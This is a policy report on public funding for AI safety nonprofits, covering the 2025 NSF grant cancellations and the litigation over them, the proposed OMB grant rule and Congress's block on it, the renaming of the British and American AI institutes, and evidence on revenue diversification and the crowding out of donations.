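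NSF argues that it cannot sufficiently reduce the risks of working with organisations that the government has already restricted. Fixed lists are also simpler to follow than a case-by-case review, and NSF hopes that using the same approach as the Department of War will reduce paperwork. This could help a nonprofit with no security specialist, though it would still have to check 12 lists.

Research groups warned that NSF's restrictions could discourage collaborations that benefit the United States, McKenzie reported on 4 December in *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions* (2026). ACE's *ED, NSF Move to Implement Elements of Pending OMB Grant Proposal* (2026) describes a similar objection from 25 higher education associations in August. The Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily also criticised the plan in *NSF's China Entity Ban Risks Undermining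 Scientific Collaboration* (2026).

There is some evidence of such an effect from earlier restrictions. In a 2023 study cited by R&D World, Xie and colleagues surveyed scientists of Chinese descent at American universities and found that 65% were worried about collaborating with China and 86% thought it had become harder to recruit international students. These scientists had particular reason to worry after a series of federal prosecutions. Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024) found that after NIH began investigating foreign ties in 2018, American life scientists who had worked with Chinese colleagues became less productive than those who had worked with other foreign colleagues. Neither study separates the effect of a ban like NSF's from that of worsening relations between the United States and China.

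The argument for a broad ban is weaker when the researchers plan to publish everything, since Chinese scientists can read the paper anyway. Working together still passes on practical knowledge that papers leave out, such as which experiments failed. In AI safety, sharing some of this knowledge may be the goal, because a Chinese system that escapes human control could harm Americans too. But the questions in a joint test of whether models can help someone build a biological weapon could be dangerous for anyone to have, so a nonprofit would have reason to restrict access to them whatever country its partners came from.

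## Cancelled grants and changes of government

A government can end a research grant early even if the recipient has done everything it promised. In 2025 the second Trump administration cancelled more than 1,500 NSF grants, often because of their subject, and courts later restored some of them. Plans for new grants can also change. Britain's AISI announced a second round of the Alignment Project in February 2026, but by August it no longer expected to hold one that year.

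### The American cancellations

NSF began cancelling grants in April 2025, three months after President Trump returned to office. It said it was ending awards that did not match its priorities, including some on DEI or misinformation. The grant terms helped it do this, because the Uniform Guidance lets an agency end an award, as far as the law allows, if the award "no longer effectuates the program goals or agency priorities". The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration often relied on such terms when it ended billions of dollars in awards across the government.

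Counts of the cancelled NSF grants differ. Grant Witness, a mostly volunteer project, listed 1,552 of them on 29 August 2025, with about $860 million still to be paid, according to Physics Today's *A crowdsourced database tracks US science grant cancellations*. It marked another 417 as possibly reinstated after appeals, court orders or settlements between universities and the government. If all 417 were restored, about one in five affected grants had been reinstated by then. Grant Witness's *NSF Report for Week of Mar 23, 2026* put the lost funding at $693 million.

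Griffin (2026) gives higher figures in *DOGE Terminated 1,752 NSF Grants Worth $1.4 Billion* and attributes the cancellations to the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting team. The $1.4 billion probably includes money grantees had already spent. Almost half of the 1,752 grants were in science education, and 320 were in the social, behavioural and economic sciences. The rest of NSF, including its computing directorate, lost about 590 grants.

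For most grantees, the risk of cancellation was fairly low. NSF made about 11,380 awards a year between 2021 and 2024. If an average award lasts three years, about 34,000 were active at any time, and the cancellations affected roughly 6% of them. The risk was much higher in subjects the administration disliked.

It is unclear whether any AI safety projects lost their grants, because these totals are broken down by directorate, not by topic. Some research on trustworthy AI was probably at risk, since the label can cover bias in algorithms and AI-made disinformation. An American grant for a project like the Alan Turing Institute's study of disinformation would have been an obvious candidate for cancellation. Research on whether a model resists human control fit neither of the subjects NSF named. Independent safety nonprofits probably lost little directly, because few of them had federal grants.

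A grant can also be at risk because of where the researchers work. In May 2025 the administration cancelled all NIH funding to Harvard. That summer NSF suspended about 300 grants at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), after the government accused the university of tolerating antisemitism. The mathematician Terence Tao was among those who lost funding until a judge ordered NSF to restore the grants. UCLA also shared one of the first Safe Learning-Enabled Systems awards, so an AI safety project could have been suspended over a dispute unrelated to its research.

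A nonprofit with a subaward is particularly at risk. If the government stops paying the university over a dispute, the university may stop paying the nonprofit, which had no part in the dispute and has little influence over how it ends. Before signing, the nonprofit should ask whether the university would keep paying during a suspension, and for how long.

In April 2026, NSF suspended 18 grants at the University of California, Berkeley, including two that a court had previously restored, according to Grant Witness (2026). Grant Witness suspects that the government was targeting a university whose researchers had beaten it in court. It also warns that public grant records omit suspensions because they are not final, and that NSF had not updated its list of cancelled grants since June 2025. In June 2026, *NSF grant data update* (Scott, 2026) described a new round of cancellations.

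NSF also made fewer new awards. It made about 8,650 in fiscal 2025, the fewest since 1985, according to the Association of American Universities. Partway through fiscal 2026 it had made 2,179, compared with an average of 5,865 by the same point in 2021 to 2024. The long government shutdown in autumn 2025 may explain some of the gap. For a nonprofit that has never held a federal grant, the drop in new awards probably matters more than the cancellations.

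### What a cancellation would cost

Suppose an American agency agreed to pay the full cost of the example organisation's £500,000 project, then cancelled the grant halfway through. The organisation could claim the £250,000 it had already spent, but it would lose the other £250,000, an eighth of its yearly budget. If the agency normally paid two months after each month's costs, it would still owe about £83,000 for finished work when it cancelled.

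The Uniform Guidance lets a grantee charge some costs that continue after a cancellation, if it committed to them properly beforehand and not because it expected the grant to end. A non-cancellable one-year cloud computing contract might qualify. Future salaries are harder to claim, because the grantee is expected to cut costs it can avoid. Buying computing month by month, even at a slightly higher price, is better than relying on an agency that has just cancelled the grant to accept the bill.

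Cancellation might also make the completed work less useful. A half-finished software tool may still be worth releasing, but an experiment that compares models over 12 months may produce no findings if it stops halfway. A nonprofit can reduce this loss by planning a publishable result for every few months of a government-funded project.

### Where grantees can sue

A federal district court can rule that an agency broke the law and strike down its decision to cancel a grant. The Court of Federal Claims hears claims for money that the government owes under a contract, but usually cannot order an agency to restart a grant. Researchers who want to finish their work therefore prefer a district court.

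The plaintiffs won an early victory on 16 June 2025, when a judge in Massachusetts ruled that NIH's cancellation of hundreds of grants was "void and illegal" (Waldman, 2025, *Federal Judge Deems Trump Administration’s Termination of NIH Grants Illegal*). The judge called the government's directives "arbitrary and capricious", said they discriminated against racial minorities and LGBTQ people, and ordered NIH to restore some of the funding.

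The Supreme Court had already taken a different view of such orders in April 2025, in a dispute over teacher-training grants. It found by five votes to four that a district court probably could not order the government to pay, because that amounted to enforcing a contract. In August it applied the same reasoning to the NIH case and suspended the order to restore about $783 million in grants. A different five-to-four majority left in place the ruling against the internal guidance behind the cancellations. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, the only member of both majorities, thought grantees should challenge the guidance in a district court and seek the money in the Court of Federal Claims.

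A nonprofit can therefore win its argument and still not get paid. *Appeals court blocks Trump's mass freeze on Biden-era grants* (Guillén, 2026) reports a similar result in a case about grants for environmental and infrastructure projects. In August 2026, an appeals court ruled against the administration's mass freeze but said that courts could not force the agencies to pay out the grants.

A small grantee may gain little from suing in the Court of Federal Claims. A business suing over an ordinary contract can seek the profit it would have made, but a grant covers only costs. If the example organisation's grant ended halfway through, it would no longer have to do £250,000 of work, so it could not expect to recover that whole sum. Its clearest loss might be the £50,000 that the grant would have paid towards rent and other overhead in the second half, and legal fees could easily exceed that.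 Judges have also disagreed about whether a grant is a contract, so the organisation might first have to argue that it is.

In *Thakur v. Trump*, researchers at the University of California sued the government themselves, although the university was the legal recipient of the grants. Because they had no contract with the government, they could argue that a contract court could not help them. They also made a constitutional claim that the government was punishing them for their views. LAist's *US Supreme Court rejects Trump’s effort to impose DEI policies* (2026) reports that the courts ordered the government to restore roughly $1 billion in grants, and that the Supreme Court refused to hear the government's appeal on 16 November 2026. CBS News' *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants* (2026) reports that the appeal concerned two agencies that had tried to cancel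 grants over the president's DEI policies.

The refusal leaves the Californian result in place but does not bind courts elsewhere. That result would also help a nonprofit less than it helps a university's researchers, because the nonprofit is usually the legal recipient of its grant and a judge could send its claim to the Court of Federal Claims. Its employees might be able to sue separately, but a team of 12 can rarely match the resources behind a university case. A nonprofit's best hope may be to benefit from a case that a larger organisation or an association brings.

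### The executive order of August 2025

On 7 August 2025 President Trump signed an order called *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking*. It required each agency to appoint a senior political official to review new funding calls and proposed awards. Scientists could still assess proposals, but officials were not to routinely approve their recommendations. Where applicable, awards had to "demonstrably advance the President's policy priorities".

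The order also directed agencies to add terms letting them end a grant for convenience, meaning without any fault by the grantee, such as when the grant no longer served the national interest. Agencies were to add these terms to existing grants too, where the law allowed. The order also directed OMB to revise the Uniform Guidance, which led to the rule proposed in May 2026.

According to the order, taxpayers had paid for ideological projects and unsafe research abroad, and applications were so complex that they favoured organisations able to pay for lawyers and grant writers. Its remedies included plainer funding calls and spreading awards beyond a small group of repeat recipients. These changes would help safety nonprofits, which are nearly all newcomers to federal funding.

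AI safety may fare better under political review than many other subjects. The administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, called for more research on interpretability, control and robustness, and AI Forge now funds all three. An applicant working on one of them can show that it serves a presidential priority. The same plan directed NIST to remove references to misinformation and DEI from its guidance on AI risks, so a nonprofit that studies biased or misleading chatbots would have a harder time. Both also face the risk that these priorities could change during a three-year grant, or even between the application and the decision.

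### The rule proposed on 29 May 2026

OMB and 41 other agencies and departments proposed to put much of the order into the general grant rules, which would make those parts harder to undo. The next president can cancel an executive order with a signature, but a new administration normally has to go through another rulemaking to replace a regulation.

| | Uniform Guidance now | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
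| Legal force | Calls itself guidance, although at least 35 agencies have adopted it | Binding, with later OMB changes applying across the participating agencies |
| Political review before an award | Not required, but the 2025 order requires it | Senior appointees must check each award against agency priorities and the national interest |
| Ending a grant | When it no longer serves programme goals or agency priorities | Whenever the agency decides that ending it is in the agency's interest |
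| Suspending a grant | Mainly when the grantee breaks the terms | Whenever the agency decides that this is in its interest |

The proposed termination clause would let an agency end a grant in the "national interest" or in the agency's own interest. The clause would override conflicting agency regulations unless a statute required them. It would also apply to "pass-through entities", such as universities that pay subawards. A university could therefore end a nonprofit's subaward in its own interest, even if the agency was happy with the project.

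The new clause would also make it harder to sue. The Supreme Court has directed grantees towards contract claims, but an agency that uses a right in the agreement has probably not breached it. According to Nonprofit Brief, the proposal would also narrow grantees' rights to appeal within the agency. A nonprofit that lost its grant this way might have to show that the government acted unconstitutionally, for example by punishing it for its opinions.

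OMB describes the rule's binding force as a clarification, since agencies have already adopted the Uniform Guidance in their own regulations. After this one joint rulemaking, OMB could also update the rules for all agencies at once, so grantees would have fewer differences between agencies to track. The argument for political control is that Congress and the president, unlike peer reviewers, answer to voters for how public money is spent. The government can already end most of its contracts for convenience, and OMB wants similar freedom to end grants.

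The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a left-leaning think tank, objects that appointees' decisions would not be subject to review, so an official could punish an applicant under the pretext that the project did not advance the president's priorities. In *Congress Should Block OMB Grantmaking Rule Permanently to Rein In Administration Abuses* (2026), it argues that the administration already delays grants through political review and cancels some for reasons unrelated to their purpose. It also cites reports that the White House considered a committee of appointees with a veto over NIH's scientific grants.

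AIBS, an association of biologists, adds that OMB admitted it could not quantify what the changes would cost. This is a serious gap because cancelling a half-finished project wastes the research the government has already paid for, and may lead universities and nonprofits to propose only short, safe projects.

Governments are entitled to set research priorities. DARPA and ARIA choose narrow topics in advance, so applicants know what work is expected. The proposed rule goes further by letting an official reject a single project that fits the published call, or stop one after the grantee has hired people for it. OMB could have addressed much of this objection by applying new priorities only to future calls, or by guaranteeing a few months' notice and pay.

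### Congress's temporary block

Universities, scientists, charities and local governments opposed the rule, and Congress responded before OMB could finish it. On 2 August 2026 senior senators from both parties announced a temporary funding bill that would block the rule, according to Roll Call's *Senate’s funding patch adds Trump requests but blocks grant rule* (2026). The House had passed its own bill without the block, but it accepted the Senate's version on 1 September after 105 national organisations urged it to. Trump signed the bill the next day.

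Section 157 of the law stops OMB from issuing this rule, or a substantially similar one, through 11 December 2026. Under the law, the rule would also have had no force until that date if OMB had issued it before the bill was enacted. OMB had planned for the rule to take effect on 1 October.

The block does not protect existing grants, which agencies can still cancel under the current terms. The 2025 order also still requires political review of new grants. AIBS wants the next version to cover agencies' own policies as well as OMB's rule.

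The block was still in force on 5 December, with six days left. *Urge Congress to Block the OMB Rule and Support Science*, an appeal to American researchers, warned that none of the proposed funding bills would renew it. According to Trapnell, the White House had reportedly suggested another temporary funding law until 31 March 2027, while some Democrats preferred one until February. Unless the temporary law renews the block, OMB can issue the final rule from 12 December.

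Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. They will have several ways to respond:

- They could renew the block in each temporary funding law, which would leave grantees waiting for the next deadline.
- They could ban the rule for the rest of the fiscal year in the full spending bills, as the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities recommends.
- They could pass a separate law to change or cancel the rule, even if OMB has already issued it.

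Trump would have to sign any of these, unless two-thirds of each house voted to override a veto. A ban inside a spending bill has the best chance, because vetoing it could shut down parts of the government. Congress has protected universities' overhead payments in a similar way every year since 2018. If OMB issues the rule in December, the new Congress could also suspend the rule with a provision modeled on Section 157.

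The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congress Must Enact Strong Guardrails for 2027 in Spending Bills* (2026) argues that the election gives Congress a chance to place wider limits on the administration. These could cover the "pocket rescission", in which the president asks Congress to cancel funding so late in the fiscal year that the money expires before Congress decides. Senator Patty Murray regretted that the September law did not restrict pocket rescissions. Without such a limit, an agency that follows every grant rule could still lose the money for its next awards.

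A nonprofit with a proposal under review should compare the final agreement with the terms in the original call before it signs. If the agency has added a right to end the grant for convenience, the nonprofit should first work out how it would pay its staff for the next few months if the grant were cancelled.

### New names for two safety institutes

Britain and the United States both removed "safety" from the names of their AI institutes in 2025. Many people in the field feared that the two governments were losing interest in the dangers of advanced AI. The governments' stated priorities did change, but their funding did not change in the way the new names suggested.

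Britain acted first, renaming its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal uses of AI.

The £5 million Challenge Fund was the institute's first new grant programme under the name AI Security Institute. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said the fund would support work on human oversight of autonomous systems as well as on misuse, according to SC Magazine UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund*. The institute continued to describe its grants as supporting both safety and security. It also went ahead with the 20 Systemic AI Safety Grants, from a programme it had opened under its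 old name. One of these grants was for the Turing Institute's study of disinformation.

In July 2025, the institute launched the Alignment Project. By February 2026 this fund had £27 million, more than three times the £8.5 million planned for the systemic grants, although companies and foundations supplied part of it. A nonprofit working on controlling advanced AI could therefore compete for much more British money after the renaming than before. Nonprofits that study bias had less reason to expect support from the institute, but other public funders might still pay for their work.

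The United States renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said regulation and censorship had held companies back in the name of national security. CAISI would be the AI industry's main contact in government, test models for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and look for hidden threats in foreign systems. It would also protect American companies from burdensome foreign regulation.

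This was a sharper political break than Britain's, but it had little direct effect on nonprofits' income, because the American institute had never had a large grant programme. The US government later announced more money for some traditional safety topics through AI Forge, although only universities can lead those projects. The institute was renamed again in 2026 but did not gain a grant programme.

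A new name can still matter before any budget changes. Staff can infer from it which projects are likely to impress ministers, and applicants may describe their work differently in response. The example organisation could present the same test of an AI agent as safety research or as a way to find security weaknesses. But it should check the priorities, funding and eligibility rules in the next call before it changes the research itself.

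### The British round that did not open

When AISI announced the first 60 Alignment Project grants in February 2026, the government said a second round was "due to open this summer" (*OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*). In March, AISI's *Our priority research areas* still said applications were expected to reopen in summer 2026. By August, the project's website said a similar programme was unlikely that year.

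The UK AI Security Institute gave no reason, so it is unclear whether the cause was a lack of money, a lack of staff or a new plan. In February, the government described £27 million as the total available for alignment research. According to the website in August, the first round had awarded more than that, so a second round would probably have needed new money. These figures do not explain why the institute or its partners did not provide it.

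AISI dropped the round without cancelling any grants, so nobody had a contract to enforce. But the effect on a nonprofit's plans could be similar to that of a cancelled grant. If the example organisation had counted on applying for £500,000 in summer 2026, it would have had to find another funder or delay the project, and it would have wasted any time already spent on the proposal. It should not have budgeted for the money anyway, because only about 7.5% of applicants won grants in the first round.

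In October 2026 the government of the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced an additional £120 million for AISI, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). This was more than four times the size of the Alignment Project. AISI began in 2023 as a government taskforce with £100 million. The Treasury said the new money would support testing, research and technical standards, but did not say over how many years AISI would spend it or whether any would go to outside organisations.

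AISI could spend all of this on its own staff and computing and still do what the Treasury described. It could also buy tests from nonprofits under service contracts, as it did from Rethink Priorities UK. A tenth of the money, £12 million, would fund grants for about 27 projects at the Alignment Project's average of £450,000. No such grants had been announced by early December.

The same package included other money that may be easier for outsiders to win. A £60 million programme to improve Britain's cyber defences includes a £25 million challenge fund, almost as large as the Alignment Project, for "UK AI and cyber security innovators". The Treasury did not say whether nonprofits could apply. Another £165 million is for biosecurity, including £100 million for a new laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. This could create work for organisations that assess how AI might help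 someone make a biological weapon, although the announcement is mainly about government facilities and medical countermeasures.

Political interest in AI safety was growing. On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Burnham also read from a letter in which AISI warned that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up development (transcript in Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). Keeping people in control was one of the Alignment Project's two main research questions, so a new round would fit the prime minister's stated aims, but AISI had still not announced a date for its next call.

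## Whether government money makes a nonprofit more stable or more independent

A government grant makes a nonprofit less dependent on its existing donors, but may not make its total income steadier. In one large study of American charities, donations fell by about three-quarters of the value of a grant, mainly because the charities cut their fundraising. Whether a grant makes research more independent depends on who supplied the money and who chose the topic.

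### Diversification and steady income

The argument for adding a government grant, as for spreading investments, is that losing one source hurts less if the others keep paying. *Revenue Diversification in Nonprofit Organizations* (Carroll and Stater, 2009) tested this on almost 300,000 American nonprofits, using data from 1991 to 2003. Organisations that drew more evenly on earned income, investments and contributions had steadier revenue than those that relied mainly on contributions, as most safety nonprofits do.

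However, *Put at Least One Egg in Another Basket*, in Stanford Social Innovation Review, reports that size mattered more than diversification. William Foster of the Bridgespan Group, which advises nonprofits, concluded from the study that the first 5% or 10% of diversification matters most. If he is right, the example organisation could get much of the benefit by adding £100,000 to £200,000 a year from a new kind of income. Foster also warned that spreading income evenly across sources does not help an organisation grow. He said 90% of the nonprofits that reach $50 million get 90% of their money from a single source, such as government.

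*How Does Nonprofit Revenue Diversification Affect Revenue Volatility*, a 2025 dissertation by Choi, examined whether diversification also helps in a crisis. It followed 10,661 American nonprofits from 2004 to 2012 and measured how far each one's revenue strayed from its own trend. In normal years, moving from one type of income to an even mix of types reduced volatility by about 15% of its average level. In the 2008 recession, most or all of this benefit disappeared, perhaps because several types of income fell together.

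Government grants themselves made revenue less steady in the years before the recession. Choi estimates that going from no government grants to relying on them entirely raised revenue volatility by 0.37 percentage points, when average volatility was about 1 point. For the recession, Choi reports a reduction of 0.31 points and concludes that grants had a steadying effect. But the equation appears to measure the recession effect as a change from normal years. If so, the two figures nearly cancel, and grants had little effect on volatility during the recession.

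Government money could help nonprofits during the recession because Washington increased some of its spending while donors had less to give and investments lost value. It might help AI safety nonprofits in a similar way if AI shares slumped. In 2025, however, the government itself caused the trouble by cancelling grants.

Other studies disagree about whether diversifying revenue in general improves a nonprofit's finances. *Does revenue diversification predict financial vulnerability among non-governmental organizations in sub-Saharan Africa?* (Despard, Nafziger-Mayegun and colleagues, 2017) found that organisations with four or more types of revenue were 87% less likely to be financially vulnerable than those with one. But *Revenue composition and financial health of nonprofit humanitarian and emergency health services*, which used data on 11,335 organisations from 2003 to 2020, found that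 diversification harmed their finances.

ChiaKo Hung and Mark Hager combined the results of many such studies in a 2019 meta-analysis. In Nonprofit Quarterly's *Is Diversification of Revenue Good for Nonprofit Financial Health*, they describe the findings as "messy and conflicting" and the arguments for and against diversification as about even. A new source of income gives an organisation more options when another fails, but it also requires new skills and administration. Hung and Hager say government contracting often has the highest administrative costs. For the example organisation, those costs would include an estimated 55 days of compliance work on a British grant.

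These results are hard to apply to a team of 12 AI researchers. Choi's closest category, "public and social benefits", combines scientific institutes with community groups and civil rights organisations. Diversification made this group's revenue steadier before the recession and less steady afterwards. Choi also kept only organisations with at least seven years of records, which leaves out many that closed and would exclude most young safety nonprofits.

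A more basic problem is that Choi's index counts types of income, not funders. A nonprofit funded by ten foundations would score as less diversified than one with a single foundation and a single government grant. For an organisation like Epoch, which got about 95% of its listed donations from one foundation, a second foundation might help as much as a government funder would.

### How grants can reduce donations

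Economists say that government money "crowds out" donations when it causes private giving to fall. This is hard to measure, because a popular charity tends to attract both grants and gifts, and a disaster such as a hurricane can increase both. Andreoni and Payne (2011), in *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?*, addressed this by using variation in grants linked to the seniority of each state's members of Congress, which should have little direct effect on donors. Their data covered 8,062 American charities between 1985 and 2002.

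A simple comparison suggested that donations rose slightly with grants. With the correction, each extra $1,000 of grants reduced donations by $757. Andreoni and Payne then separated the charity's reaction from the donors':

- The charity spent $141 less on fundraising. Each fundraising dollar brought in about $5.64, so this cost it roughly $800 in donations.
- Donors themselves gave about $40 more, perhaps because they took the grant as a sign of quality.

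After adding back the $141 it saved, the charity was only about $384 better off for each $1,000 it received. The estimated fall in donations is imprecise, with a 95% range of roughly $180 to $1,340, and it depends on which charities are in the sample. It was $548 without crime and legal charities, and $1,262 with environmental groups added.

The wider evidence on whether government support reduces donations is less discouraging. *Government support and charitable donations* (2017), a review of earlier research, found that about two-thirds of estimates showed donations falling as government support rose, and a third showed them rising. An extra $1 of government support reduced donations by an average of $0.64 in experiments but raised them by $0.06 in other data. IZA World of Labor's *Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations?* also finds little evidence of crowding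 out.

One possible explanation for the gap is that people in an experiment know what the government has given, while ordinary donors often do not. A safety nonprofit's main donor is more like the people in the experiment, since a foundation usually asks about other income before making a grant. It may sensibly decide that its money would do more good at an organisation the government has not funded. That could be good for the field, but the nonprofit would have no more money than before.

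The effect on fundraising could also differ for a small research group. Andreoni and Payne studied food banks, shelters and similar services, which spent an average of $91,000 a year on fundraising. In a small research group, fundraising may mostly take up the director's time. A director who spends that time on claims and progress reports may unintentionally neglect the foundations, so it is worth reserving some days for fundraising.

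Suppose the example organisation gets £1.6 million of its £2 million from one foundation, and all its donations are unrestricted. It then wins a grant that pays the full £500,000 cost of its project. The table shows what happens if donations stay the same and if the main donor cuts its gift by 75% of the grant, which is close to Andreoni and Payne's estimate.

| | Before the grant | Donations unchanged | Main donor gives £375,000 less |
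|---|---|---|---|
| Main donor | £1.6 million | £1.6 million | £1.225 million |
| Other donors | £400,000 | £400,000 | £400,000 |
| Government | Nothing | £500,000 | £500,000 |
| Total income | £2 million | £2.5 million | £2.125 million |
| Main donor's share | 80% | 64% | 58% |
| Money the organisation can direct itself | £2 million | £2 million | £1.625 million |

The organisation looks most diversified in the last column, but it has the least freedom there because it must spend £500,000 on the project the government approved and has £375,000 less for everything else. Before accepting a grant, it should therefore ask its main donor whether the next gift will be smaller.

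### What nonprofits cut when government money stopped

About a third of American nonprofit service providers had their government funding disrupted in the first half of 2025, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *A Third of U.S. Nonprofits That Serve Communities Lost Government Funding* (2025), which draws on a nationally representative survey of 2,737 organisations conducted with the Urban Institute, a think tank. Levey's *Nonprofits Felt Fed Funding Cuts Before The Shutdown* reports that 21% of these providers lost at least some government funding, 27% faced a delay, pause or freeze, and 6% received an order to stop work.

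The nonprofits with disrupted funding were more likely than others to cut staff, programmes and future hiring, according to George Mason University's *Nonprofit Trends and Impacts Study*. One of the hardest hit was the Center for Neighborhood Technology, an urban policy group in Chicago. It lost about $1 million, or 27% of its 2025 funding for internal operations, when governments cancelled or paused some of its grants and contracts. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that it laid off five of its 20 employees, reduced pay and put senior leaders on unpaid leave for some days.

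The Chicago group is more like a safety nonprofit than most of the surveyed organisations are. A £500,000 grant would be a quarter of the example organisation's current spending. If it lost the grant and cut staff in the same proportion as the Chicago group did, it would lay off three of its 12 people.

Private money was unreliable too. In a Center for Effective Philanthropy survey of 408 nonprofit leaders in August and September 2025, 69% reported cuts from at least one source, whether government, foundations or individuals (*New CEP Study Reveals a Nonprofit Sector in Crisis*). Nearly a third had reduced their services, and 46% worried that their organisation would have to close or merge. All the nonprofits surveyed had support from at least one large foundation, but this did not fully protect them.

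The same research group surveyed 380 nonprofits in February 2026 and found that 39% were running a deficit, up from 22% in 2022 (Axios, *Nonprofits say they are in a crisis*, 2026). Of those in deficit, 56% named lower-than-expected foundation income as a leading cause (NonProfit PRO, *State of Nonprofits 2026*). Government cuts may be partly responsible for that shortfall, because organisations that lost public money turned to foundations and increased the competition for donations.

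AI safety nonprofits probably felt less of this competition, because donations to AI safety were growing quickly and a food bank that loses a federal grant is unlikely to apply to a foundation's AI programme. The surveys show how much damage a sudden loss of government money can cause when it pays for permanent staff. They cannot show that the affected organisations would have been better off without government money, since many had used it for years to provide services they could not otherwise have afforded.

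### Company money in a public fund

Supporters of public funding hope it will free safety research from both AI companies and a few rich donors. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* says diverse funding helps FAR.AI keep its research independent while it works with AI companies and governments. This is an argument for having several funders rather than for public money in particular, and one of FAR.AI's main supporters was the industry-backed AI Safety Fund.

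Public money may not be free of company influence either, since the Alignment Project's backers include OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic. OpenAI accounted for £5.6 million of the £12 million added in February 2026, enough for about 12 projects at the average grant size.

OpenAI has said that its money does not affect which projects win. The timing makes this plausible for the first round, because the UK AI Security Institute announced OpenAI's support on the same day as the winners, seven months after publishing its research priorities, although the two organisations may have been talking for some time. Reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. For a nonprofit, this is a much better arrangement than asking OpenAI for a grant directly, because the company does not decide which of its critics get funded.

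A fund that hopes a company will contribute again still has some reason to avoid topics that would embarrass the company, even if the company never asks it to. Coalition members could also fund particular projects themselves and set their own limits on publication, so a nonprofit should find out who is funding its project.

LawZero accepted a grant from this mixed fund. Its founder, Yoshua Bengio, called the research a crucial investment in preventing harmful behaviour by AI. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research welcomed the project because technical research could both reduce the risks and show how severe they are. Both men advise the fund. The UK AI Security Institute published their statements, which are about the value of the research, not who pays for it.

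### Who chooses the research

Government calls for proposals can pull a nonprofit's research towards the government's priorities, because a proposal that does not fit the topic has little chance of being funded. An organisation that rewrote its plans for each of AISI's three calls would have changed direction twice in nine months.

The funder's influence continues after the first application. AISI helped shortlisted applicants to the Alignment Project with their proposals, including their theory of change, meaning how the research would lead to safer AI. This probably improved many proposals, but an applicant would find it hard to refuse a suggestion from the institute that was about to decide on its grant.

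Foundations have priorities too, and a nonprofit with one large donor may follow that donor's opinions closely even if the donor never publishes a call for proposals. Government priorities are at least public, and rejected applicants can see what the winners are working on. Hung and Hager leave open whether answering to many funders is better than answering to one. That probably depends on how much unrestricted money the organisation has. With £2 million of unrestricted donations, the example organisation can ignore a call that does not suit it. If it needs the next grant to pay its researchers, it may have to apply anyway.

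A grant mostly pays for an organisation's own agenda if the organisation would want to do the project with a donor's money. If the idea came from the funder's call for proposals, the organisation is closer to a contractor, even if the agreement is labelled a "grant".

### Credibility with officials and universities

Some economists think a government grant signals quality and so attracts other funders, but this theory has only modest support. The extra $40 that donors gave in Andreoni and Payne's study is consistent with it, but also with another explanation they offer, that the grant let the charity expand and reach more people. *Government support and charitable donations* found that central government support was associated with higher donations, while measures combining several levels of government tended to be associated with lower ones. *Crowding-out or crowding-in*, by de Wit, Bekkers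 and Wiepking, considers signalling among four theories of how public money affects giving and finds that none explains the evidence well.

Winning a grant should be a stronger signal to other funders when the reviewers know the subject and reject most applicants. The Alignment Project meets both conditions, since it funded about 7.5% of applications and its advisers include the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser of Berkeley and Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon. A foundation that already employs AI safety specialists would learn less from the grant decision than one new to the field.

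Officials may not need a government grant as a signal that a nonprofit is credible. FAR.AI won its contract from the European AI Office after reporting no government grants in 2024, and METR advises the same office while relying mainly on donations. For both, a record of relevant research seems to have been enough. A grant could do more for a newer group unknown to officials, particularly if it comes with regular calls with the institute's researchers.

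A nonprofit that has managed a public grant may be able to reassure a university considering it for a subaward by showing timesheets, audited accounts and a final report that a government accepted.
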